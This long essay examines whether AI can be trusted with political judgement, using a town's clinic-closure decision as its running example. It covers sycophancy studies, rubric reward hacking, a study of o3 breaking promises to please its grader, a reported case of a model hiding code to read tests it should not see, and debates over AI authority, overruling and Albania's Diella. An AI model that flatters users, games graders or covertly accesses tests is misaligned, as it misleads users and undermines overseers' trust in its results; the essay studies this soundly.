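People often approve of advice that agrees with them, so a system that learns from approval can become *sycophantic*, meaning that it flatters its users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested how this affects people who were in conflict with someone. Those who got advice from a sycophantic model became less willing to try to repair the conflict. They also trusted the model more, rated its answers higher and said they were more likely to use it again. Training a model on those ratings would make it more sycophantic.

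Being less willing to make peace is not always a mistake, since the other person may be in the wrong. But an exploratory analysis in the same study found that the sycophantic model was much less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. This is a fault whoever is right, and it would be a serious one in political advice. A councillor who already favours closing the south clinic might get a well-written case for closure that hardly mentions the people who use it. One of those people could ask the same system and get an equally convincing case for keeping it open.

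A town could test for this by sending the system the same file twice, once with a covering letter from a supporter of the closure and once with a letter from an opponent. The recommendation should stay the same unless a letter contains new information.

### When criteria reward padding

When a model grades answers against written criteria, the model in training can still learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, even though the grader has no feelings to flatter. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and long-windedness as the usual exploits.

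Mahmoud and colleagues measured the problem by training a fairly small model on medical and scientific questions. A weak model, GPT-4o-mini, applied the criteria in some runs, and a stronger model did in others. A panel of three leading models then checked the results. The researchers calculated how often all three disagreed with the grader on criteria it had newly begun to count as met.

With the weak grader, the share of newly credited improvements that no panel member recognised rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger grader, the share was much lower and showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones.

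Both graders made similar mistakes. About a third of the time, they accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. They also credited points that an answer only implied, or accepted on-topic statements that didn't make the required point. For example, a clinic rubric might require an answer to explain how elderly users would travel north and what it would cost them, and the grader might accept "transport will be available".

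A better grader still didn't guarantee better answers. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model to the original, but judges who assessed the answers as a whole preferred the original. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The judges were AI models, although the panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. Medicine and science also have facts to check answers against. Rubrics for political decisions would probably be worse, because the people writing them would disagree about what to include.

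Developers can make the grader harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found that models exploit rubrics in practice, and proposes a one-line change to the reward so that models can't easily score well with a fixed template. This makes padding less effective, but it can't add a consideration that nobody put in the rubric, such as the fact that some people visit the south clinic for company.

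### Siding with the grader

A model could also learn a more general habit of working out what its grader wants and doing that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, nobody can tell such a model from one that does what they intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart by changing what a model has learned about its grader.

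The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were swapped. The documents covered only these preferences, so the copies had no examples of AI behaviour to imitate. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

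They did this with an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3 from the same training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader preferred completion | Broke it when the grader preferred honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was far more sensitive to the grader's preferences, and it often made the choice explicit in its written reasoning. The same trend appeared with trivial matters of coding style, where the researchers had no reason to expect a model to have a preference. To check the method, they trained other models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

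These versions of o3 had no safety training and the tests mostly involved coding, so a council can't use the percentages to predict how a finished product would treat its planning files. They do show that the habit can grow during training meant to improve capabilities. The habit doesn't depend on flattery or rubrics either, since the grader in the documents scores code automatically. Automatic checks also have loopholes. Højmark and colleagues recount that when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its submissions to get information about tests it wasn't supposed to see.

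The later version mostly kept its promise when it had learned that the grader valued honesty, so the 9% could be encouraging if developers can build a grader that values the right things. But Højmark and colleagues say that a model of this kind is unreliable when the grader is flawed or missing. Political advice often involves both problems, because nobody has a perfect rubric for closing a clinic and nobody scores most of the recommendations that a council receives.

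The habit would also make test results less informative. A system that recognises a test of moral reasoning could give the answer the examiners want, but handle a real planning file differently. More training might not help, because a model that reliably predicts what its grader wants earns as much reward as one with good aims.

### Does skill carry over?

Training on checkable tasks may still improve judgement indirectly. A model that has learned to look for errors in its own proofs might also notice that a clinic plan relies on a bus that no longer runs. It could also learn to compare alternatives before answering, or to recheck its work when two figures conflict. These skills don't determine how much the danger to the elderly should count, but they could still help, because many bad decisions come from missing a fact or contradicting oneself.

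Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score as well as on checkable ones. In one task, models had to design a new test of AI systems, and METR's staff assessed the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is closer to weighing values than any programming task.

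*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there were few such tasks. METR's Matt Putz said they are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The improvement also doesn't prove that skill carried over from maths and code, because developers also train models using approval and rubrics, and models learn more from text as they improve. A more direct test would compare one model before and after training on checkable tasks alone. Researchers could give both versions the long planning file with one important sentence about the Tuesday visitors, and see which was more likely to use that sentence.

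Checkable tasks may also make AI seem better at ordinary work than it is. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with data on how AI performs inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, which Faisal puts at about 16 and 9 minutes respectively. Most of that gap presumably comes from unclear instructions and messy code rather than conflicts of value, but town governments have messy files too.

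The lack of an automatic check matters more for some parts of a decision than for others. Forecasts eventually prove right or wrong, and AI systems have roughly caught up with professional forecasters. Surveys can test predictions of what residents will accept, and votes can test whether a compromise is popular. Only the weighing of values can't be checked against an outside event. That suggests the same AI recommendation will come to combine excellent estimates of the consequences with much less reliable advice on which of them matters most.

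### Waiting for results

The obvious way to train political judgement is to reward a model according to how things turn out. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument about the similar problem of training a model's taste in research. Even expert reviewers often can't tell how important an idea will be, so on this view only the idea's eventual effect on the world can settle the question, and substitutes such as AI judges, human preferences or simulations won't be good enough.

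Politics is at least as slow. If the effects of a closure take two years to appear, a program that checks one proof a minute could check more than a million of them while the town waits for one result. And a single result says little, because luck affects it. Suppose an adviser picks the better of two plans 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of telling this adviser from a coin toss, at the usual standard of evidence, researchers would need about

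((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 194 decisions.

Here 1.96 comes from the standard of evidence and 0.84 from the 80% chance. A town that made ten such decisions a year would need more than nineteen years, and it would also have to know how each rejected plan would have turned out. Two hundred towns that shared their results could finish much sooner, especially if some of them chose between plans at random. But they would have to agree on what to measure, and if they measured only hospital admissions, the system would learn to ignore loneliness.

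Debate could provide a reward without the wait. Two copies of a model argue for different plans, and the one that persuades a judge earns the reward. This could work well when a plan depends on a fact the judge might miss. A councillor judging the case for closing the south clinic might not notice that it relies on a cancelled bus, but the other copy could earn the reward by pointing this out, and the councillor could check the timetable. Debate works less well when both sides agree on the facts but differ over how much they matter. The judge then has nothing to look up, and the reward goes to whichever copy is more persuasive or closer to the judge's own opinion.

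Expert panels know more than ordinary raters and could spend a day on a case, but they are expensive, and a system trained to match them would also learn their mistakes. It might help to draw panels from the groups a decision affects and to base the reward for a recommendation on its lowest rating from any group, much as the project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders scored statements. This would make it harder for the system to earn a high reward by flattering one side. It could also teach the system to write vague recommendations that nobody minds, so the panel would have to rate specific plans.

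### How far AI will get

People who study AI disagree about how much further it will advance. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet instead of treating it as a separate species that might become superintelligent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

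*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform people working with AI at forecasting or persuasion. It also predicts that AI's largest economic effects will take decades, because organisations change slowly. It gives the example of factories, which took about forty years to become more productive with electricity because their owners had to redesign them. If these predictions are right, a planner with a good AI system will keep up with the same system working alone, and removing the planner will do little to improve the town's decisions.

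A critic argues in *AI is not normal technology* that events are proving the predictions about forecasting and persuasion wrong. The 2026 forecasting contests don't show this, because AI only matched the professionals, who were not working in teams built around the best AI. The forecasting prediction would be in doubt if AI alone began to beat such teams by a clear margin.

The reasoning behind the prediction also covers only part of social judgement. Chance limits how well anyone can forecast an election, but many political mistakes have nothing to do with chance. For example, a survey can correct politicians who misjudge public support. AI could therefore do much better than most councils without doing better than the best forecasters. Nobody has identified a similar limit on how well values can be weighed, and the difficulty there is knowing what would count as an improvement.

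Others expect AI to overtake people at nearly everything within years, largely because it is speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses a METR report that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and writes that, by simple extrapolation, AI that fully improves itself is less than a year away. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to take over all AI research sooner than he had thought. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because experiments also need computing power, which may run short.

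Forecasters have repeatedly been too cautious about AI, but correcting for this is difficult. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that by the end of the year the best models would succeed half the time on software tasks of about 24 hours. Seven weeks later, after a new model had reached about 12 hours, she called that guess much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, but it comes from new and harder tasks, so the two are not strictly comparable.

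If AI takes over AI research, it will have to choose which ideas are worth pursuing, a kind of judgement with slow feedback. Success would be good evidence that machines can learn judgement without constant checking. It would be weaker evidence that they can learn to judge questions of value, because a research idea eventually works or fails. Faster research also can't shorten the wait for two years of hospital admissions data. But a more capable system might need fewer results, just as an experienced planner may learn a great deal from a dozen closures.

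Researchers could test the two views by giving the same planning files every year to an AI system alone and to planners who use it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the planners should keep up with the system, at least in their forecasts. If the others are right, the planners' changes should soon make the forecasts worse and introduce more errors than they remove. Researchers could score the forecasts and errors directly, but they would still need a panel to compare how the planners and the system weigh the young against the old.

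## Who may decide, and what happens when people only sign off

Suppose an AI system made clearly better forecasts than the planners who use it, and a panel drawn from all the affected groups preferred how it weighed the interests of the young against those of the old. The council would still have to ask whether the system should choose which clinic to close.

### A duty to use the better method

In 2019 Fiona McEvoy, who writes about the ethics of technology, argued that governments could have a moral duty to use an AI system that provably makes better decisions. Politicians owe the people they govern the best decisions they can make with reasonable effort. McEvoy thinks this duty extends to their methods, so they must use such a system unless they have an exceptional reason not to. Similarly, a hospital that knew of a safer operation but kept performing the old one would wrong its patients,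 however careful its surgeons were.

McEvoy draws on the political philosopher Jason Brennan's *competence principle*. Under this principle, a government is presumed to act unjustly if it takes away people's life, liberty or property, or seriously harms their prospects, through decisions it makes incompetently or in bad faith.

McEvoy's conclusion is modest. The duty applies only if the system is ethical as well as accurate, and it requires politicians to consult the system, not to obey it. But her premises seem to support more than that. Suppose there are two options, the system picks the better one 90% of the time and the council 80%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in

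0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%

of cases, and the system will be right in 18 of every 26 disagreements. A council that consults the system but always follows its own view will still be right only 80% of the time. It can beat the system's 90% only if more than half of its overrulings are correct. If politicians must use the best method, they should usually defer, unless they know something the system doesn't.

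One objection is that nobody can hold a machine to account. McEvoy answers that accountability exists either to punish people or to prevent the same harm from happening again, and that prevention matters more. A machine and all its copies can learn from a mistake at once, while politicians are known for repeating theirs.

Accountability also lets people replace those who govern them. Voters who want different priorities can dismiss a council even if it made no mistakes. Correcting a machine's errors doesn't give them that power.

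McEvoy also addresses disagreement about which outcomes are best. She replies that if it is hard to tell whether the system chose the best option, it is also hard to tell that it did any real damage. This reply undermines her argument, because people who can't tell whether the system did damage also can't tell whether it did better than the council. The duty applies only to provably better methods, so it might never apply to the most disputed questions.

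In *A Shallow Defence of a Technocracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Henrik Skaug Sætra imagines AI that can make better policy than people can, and considers objections about participation, machines' lack of morality, transparency and accountability. He concludes that these objections don't defeat the case for letting such AI make policy if people control society's direction and basic goals and have a backup in case the system fails.

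The condition about goals is harder to meet than it looks, because agreeing on basic goals doesn't settle how they rank in a particular case. Residents could give the system more precise instructions, for example that one hospital stay counts as much as fifty missed appointments. But they would need a great many such instructions, and the system would make the value judgement wherever they gave none.

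### Being right and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but in *Democratic Authority* (2008) he denies that this gives them a right to rule. He calls the inference from knowing better to having that right the *expert/boss fallacy*. For example, a neighbour who is a dietitian may know what you should eat, but has no right to control your diet.

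Estlund holds that political power needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Even if some residents are wiser than the rest, others can reasonably dispute who they are. Likewise, a resident could accept that a machine forecasts hospital admissions better than anyone and still reasonably reject its answer on what the town owes older residents.

The philosopher Joseph Raz makes the best case for the other side. He held that an authority is normally legitimate if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging for themselves. By this standard, a machine that decided better could have real authority over the council. But Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. The dispute is then whether the clinics are such a matter. A town's choice of whom to burden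 is somewhere between choosing a spouse, which clearly is one, and timing traffic lights, which clearly isn't.

If a machine never made mistakes and everyone knew it, nobody could reasonably dispute its expertise, so Estlund would lose one reason for denying it authority. His distinction between being right and being in charge would still hold, but defenders of democracy would have to explain what the machine lacked.

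### A ruler that makes no mistakes

John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) adapts Estlund's argument to government by algorithm. He worries that people will be unable to take part in decisions about their own lives or understand the reasons for them. He doubts that people can prevent this, either by resisting such systems or by adapting themselves and their institutions to them, without giving up other things they value.

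A perfect machine might solve the problem of understanding if it could explain its reasons to anyone who asked, but it would still leave the problem of participation. Residents could understand exactly why the south clinic had closed and still have had no part in the decision.

Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* uses a similar thought experiment to test the usual defences of democracy. Its "algocrat" has read everything in digital form, including criticism of the bias in that material. It knows what citizens want but isn't bound by their wishes, and governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good.

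Some philosophers value democracy because it tends to protect rights, keep the peace and make countries richer. They can object to today's AI as biased and vulnerable to hacking. But Lechterman argues that if engineers fixed these faults, these philosophers would have to accept a moral obligation to hand power to it.

Others value democracy because it treats people as equals. Giving some people more power suggests that they are wiser or matter more. Lechterman doubts that this defence works against the algocrat, which would not live among people or enjoy the privileges of a ruling class. He may be conceding too much. Somebody would own the computers, install the updates and be able to switch the system off, and those people could have more power than everyone else. The objection disappears only if nobody controls the machine, but then nobody could fix it if it turned out to have a fault,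 which would be a worse problem.

A third defence is that people have an interest in seeing their society as something they made, and might feel alienated if a machine ran it for them. This objection applies fully even to a perfect machine, but Lechterman says it is unclear how much weight it should have, since many people might accept some alienation in return for much less injustice. A resident who casts one vote among thousands, and loses, may not feel that they made the town's decisions either, but they can campaign, stand for the council and try again.

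A perfect decider would also have no advantage when two options are on a par, because neither choice would be a mistake. If closing the north clinic and shortening the hours are on a par, the machine's ability to make better decisions is no reason to let it choose between them.

In practice, nobody could know that a machine was perfect. People would need to check its decisions, hear complaints and be able to replace it to find out whether it was still working. The objections about control and accountability are therefore much stronger against any machine that people could build than against Lechterman's algocrat.

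### What the adviser decides

Most governments that use AI for important decisions say that it only advises and that people decide. This keeps the authority with people, but an adviser can have a great deal of power without having authority.

The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 how much power comes from making the proposal. Suppose the town spends £2 million a year on home nursing, and the council thinks £6 million would be right. Its adviser wants £9 million and presents a single plan, which the council can only accept or reject. If the council rejects it, spending stays at £2 million, £4 million below what the council wants. The council prefers any plan that comes closer than that, so it will accept anything between £2 million and £10 million, including the adviser's £9 million.

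The council made the final decision freely and knew all the figures, but the result was still what the adviser wanted. If the council could amend the plan, it would choose £6 million. Its power depends more on being able to write proposals than on being able to reject them.

This can happen even if an AI system has no goal of its own. Somebody may have set it to look for the largest saving, or it may have learned in training to give more weight to whatever its graders noticed.

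Even a neutral list of options involves value judgements. A system that reads twelve plans and presents three has rejected the other nine. It might reject a plan for saving only 95% of the required sum, even though councillors would gladly have found the rest elsewhere to keep both clinics open. The order of the plans also matters, because the last one to enter a series of votes can have an advantage, and a busy reader may look carefully only at the first. The choice of options also affects how each one looks, since listing "close both clinics" makes closing one look moderate.

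A summary can also favour one option without saying anything false. Suppose closing the south clinic would raise hospital admissions from 600 to 620 a year. All these sentences would be accurate:

- Admissions would rise by about 3%.
- Twenty more people a year would need hospital care, most of them elderly.
- More than 99% of the clinic's 4,000 users would avoid an extra hospital stay.

A summary leaves things out, so somebody has to judge what matters. The council could ask for two summaries, each making the best case for a different plan, and have someone who uses neither clinic read the full file. It could also ask the system to list the plans it rejected, with a one-sentence reason for each.

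### How often people overrule a machine

In some offices, people hardly ever use their power to overrule a system's recommendations. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* (Gur, Hameiri and Maaravi, 2024) cites a Polish system that recommended how to allocate help to unemployed people. Clerks were supposed to review each recommendation but questioned fewer than 1% of them. Poland introduced the system in 2014 and abandoned it in 2019, after the country's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system's legal basis.

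Even careful clerks would rarely overrule an excellent system, so a low rate of overruling doesn't prove that the clerks were careless. But if 100 of every 1,000 recommendations were wrong, clerks who changed fewer than ten would leave more than 90 mistakes in place, even if every change was correct. An office could test whether its clerks check carefully by secretly adding some clearly wrong recommendations and counting how many they catch.

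Clerks also have reasons to agree with the system that are unrelated to the merits of a case. Overruling it takes time and usually requires a written explanation, and a clerk who overrules it is more likely to be blamed for a bad result than one who follows it. Yet a clerk who follows it could still be blamed, because signing a recommendation makes the clerk responsible for a decision that the system in effect made. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for people who take the blame for a system they hardly control.

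In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues gave a judge a risk score in a random selection of bail cases. The score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. In a later analysis, the algorithm's recommendations alone did worse than the judge's decisions, whether or not the judge had seen the score. Following the recommendations more closely would probably have made the judge's decisions worse.

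When Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that people with higher scores got longer sentences and people with lower scores got shorter ones. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, partly because judges kept being lenient with young offenders, who are more likely to reoffend. This leniency would be a mistake if judges only cared about preventing crime, but they may also have thought that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old. The score didn't measure blame, and human decision-makers are supposed to add that kind of value judgement.

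People can also add bias. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave 340 judges a description of an offender and varied whether he was poor and whether the file included a risk assessment. The assessment made judges less likely to jail the richer offender and more likely to jail the poorer one, although the risk information was the same. Testing the algorithm alone would not have revealed this difference.

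So having a person in charge can mean that the machine effectively decides, that the person ignores it, or that the person uses it selectively. The results come from different places and fairly simple scoring tools, so they don't show how often a council would overrule a language model that writes persuasive explanations. Judges have high status and secure jobs, and must often give reasons in public, which may make them more willing to disagree with the machine than a clerk with a queue would be.

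### Making decisions open to challenge

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes an old version of this problem. Governments need experts to deal with complicated matters, but courts, legislatures and the public can't easily understand what the experts do. The usual remedy is to require more records and reasons, which eventually become hard to understand too. For example, a recent change to a single US air-quality limit took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page introduction.

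Caputo distinguishes understanding the reasons for a decision from identifying who is responsible for it. When a clerk signs a machine's recommendation, a resident knows whom to blame but may not learn why the town refused the taxi.

Caputo thinks AI could make government easier to oversee, because the public and the courts could use it to search huge files and find the assumptions that matter. He proposes that agencies keep a file on each system, covering its purpose, tests and versions. An update that changed how the system applied a rule would count as amending the rule and require the same procedure as any other amendment. Courts would then defer to agencies that had properly audited their systems, rather than to expertise as such.

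These proposals would let the man who drives only by day find out which version of the system refused him and whether its makers had tested it on people like him. The proposals would do less to settle how much weight old people should get, because somebody still has to choose the standard an audit uses.

There is already a lot to audit. Caputo reports that US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 of them as high-impact.

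### Albania's AI minister

The best-known case of AI in government office is Diella, which Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented as a minister in September 2025. It was supposed to take over decisions on public contracts and remove corruption from them. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that Albania's information agency built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI before the government gave it ministerial rank.

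Thirty-nine opposition MPs asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the presidential decrees concerning Diella. The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026, according to Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026). But it held that using AI can't change who exercises public powers or who answers for them, and that a technological tool can't create, extend, transfer or replace those powers. It also held that the decrees set no legal rules and created no new ministry, according to Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026).

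Diella therefore keeps its title, but it is legally a tool, and people are responsible for whatever they do with it. Although the opposition lost the case, the judgment supports the principle that a government can't give a machine authority by calling it a minister.

The case also shows the limits of an adviser that can't take bribes, because people still choose what information it gets, how it scores bids and when to use it. After Diella's first year, the agency that developed it was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig public tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegations are against the agency and don't show that Diella rigged anything. In Zëri's *Rama* (2026), the prime minister defends Diella before the United Nations as a way to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable.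 Better evidence of Diella's effect would be whether more companies now bid for contracts, what the government pays, and how many awards the losing bidders successfully challenge.

### Presidents who ask a chatbot

Politicians more often use AI without giving it a title. In South Korea, President Lee Jae Myung wanted the heads of two investigative and prosecution agencies to attend cabinet meetings. The opposition objected that the agencies might have to investigate the president or his government. Yi (2026), in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*, reports that Lee posted answers from Google's Gemini in October. According to those answers, the objection contradicted the law that places the agencies under the president's authority.

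Opposition politicians then asked Gemini themselves. One reported an answer that attendance could make the agencies look less independent, and another reported an answer that regular attendance was inappropriate. A third accused President Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". Lee Jun-seok, a former leader of a smaller opposition party, asked, "why not just replace the president with Gemini?"

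The answers may not conflict. It is a factual question whether the law places the agencies under the president, but whether their heads should sit in his cabinet meetings depends on how much the appearance of independence matters. Lee's office said he had used Gemini only to check facts about the law, not to ask how to govern. Those facts could not settle the argument he used them in, because a president can have authority over an agency without its head attending his meetings.

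Publishing the answer at least let others challenge it. *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026) contrasts Lee with Donald Trump, who told reporters that he uses AI but declined to say how. Senator Tommy Tuberville has said he consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects such as Medicare. Han also cites researchers Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, who note that chatbots can answer the same question differently each time.

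Undisclosed AI use seems fairly common in parliaments. According to a study reported in Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026), up to 15% of parliamentary speeches in the UK and Sweden contained text written by AI, and none of the politicians had told voters. A speaker may have settled on a position before asking AI for help with the wording, so this doesn't show that AI made the politicians' decisions. But voters can't tell whether it did, and a first draft can shape the speaker's opinion.

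Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* that AI may strengthen leaders' biases by presenting their own assumptions back to them as objective analysis. Research on flattering chatbots makes this plausible. A human adviser can also flatter a president, but a president who knows the adviser wants promotion has a reason to be suspicious.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks there is no simple way to check whether a president is using AI well. *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (Bryson, 2026) argues that the more powerful people are, the more they need people around them who hold them to account. Leaders should also say where their information comes from so that people can check it. A chatbot may cite a source it didn't use to produce its answer, but a reader can still check whether the source supports the answer. For hard questions, Bryson asks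 several independent models, preferably from different countries. This helps less if the models make similar mistakes, as models did when predicting social norms.

A president with reliable AI might also need fewer officials, and so face fewer people who could resist an unlawful order by resigning, leaking it or working slowly. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that human limitations still constrained earlier expansions of presidential power, and that AI removes those limitations. If a system that does whatever the president says replaces a thousand officials, government may become more efficient but lose one of its checks, even if the system decides nothing for itself.

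### What people say they would accept

Surveys give very different impressions of whether the public wants AI to govern, largely because their questions differ. The largest recent series comes from the Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI. One of its surveys covered 1,103 people in 69 countries. The table compares that survey with the Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* and a 2021 IE University survey that Lechterman cites.

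| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| IE University | Would you support replacing at least some politicians with AI? | 51% of Europeans, 31% of Britons, 40% of Americans and over 75% of Chinese respondents said yes |
| Collective Intelligence Project, 2025 | Do people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives? | 58% did |
| Collective Intelligence Project, later survey | Could AI make better decisions on your behalf than your representatives? | 36.6% agreed |
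| Same survey | How would you most like community decisions handled? | 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them, 8.4% a human deciding for them, and 49.7% an AI that helps them understand while they decide |
| Same survey | If AI decided more accurately than people, should it decide the rules everyone lives under? | 65.8% said never |

The questions are paraphrased, but the differences between them matter. Someone who trusts a chatbot more than a politician may simply distrust politicians. In the 2025 results, 55% trusted chatbots but about 34% trusted the companies that make them, so many people would presumably object if one of those companies ran their town.

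At most about one in ten of the people who thought AI could decide better wanted it to decide for them, and the rest preferred some other arrangement. Most people also rejected AI rule-making when asked to assume that AI was more accurate. They seem to accept Estlund's distinction between being right and having the authority to decide. One widely supported reason was that people, unlike the AI, are affected by the decisions.

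But only 8.4% wanted another human to decide for them, although elected councils do that. People therefore resist AI partly because they don't want anyone else to decide for them. Nearly half of the respondents also said that one of the main barriers to having a say was that their view would change nothing.

The samples are a serious limitation. The project recruited people online, and 67% of those in the later survey were under 35. The project calls that survey a structured dialogue, not a representative poll. The elderly users of the south clinic could answer quite differently.

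*Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* describes a separate survey in the UK and Japan with a similar result. Respondents were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool, but strongly resisted handing democratic decisions to machines.

Attitudes to AI also depend on who would decide otherwise. Gur and colleagues surveyed 703 Jewish Israelis in April 2023, during protests against a right-wing government's plan to weaken the courts. People on the left and in the centre supported AI in government decisions more than people on the right. They may be more open to new technology, or they may have wanted AI to restrain a government they feared. Gur and colleagues also cite research showing that support for AI decisions is higher in countries with more corruption, which may help explain the appeal of a minister like Diella.

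Public opinion could therefore change if AI improved or politicians got worse. If authority depends on consent, residents could authorise a machine to make some decisions, just as they authorise a council. In the later survey, a third of people already preferred an AI that quickly applied existing rules over a longer meeting in person. The town could let an AI decide taxi claims for two years and then vote on whether to continue. Claimants would have the right to appeal to a person with the time and power to overrule the AI. Letting it decide which clinics to close would be much riskier, because reversing a closure could mean finding a new building and rehiring the nurses.
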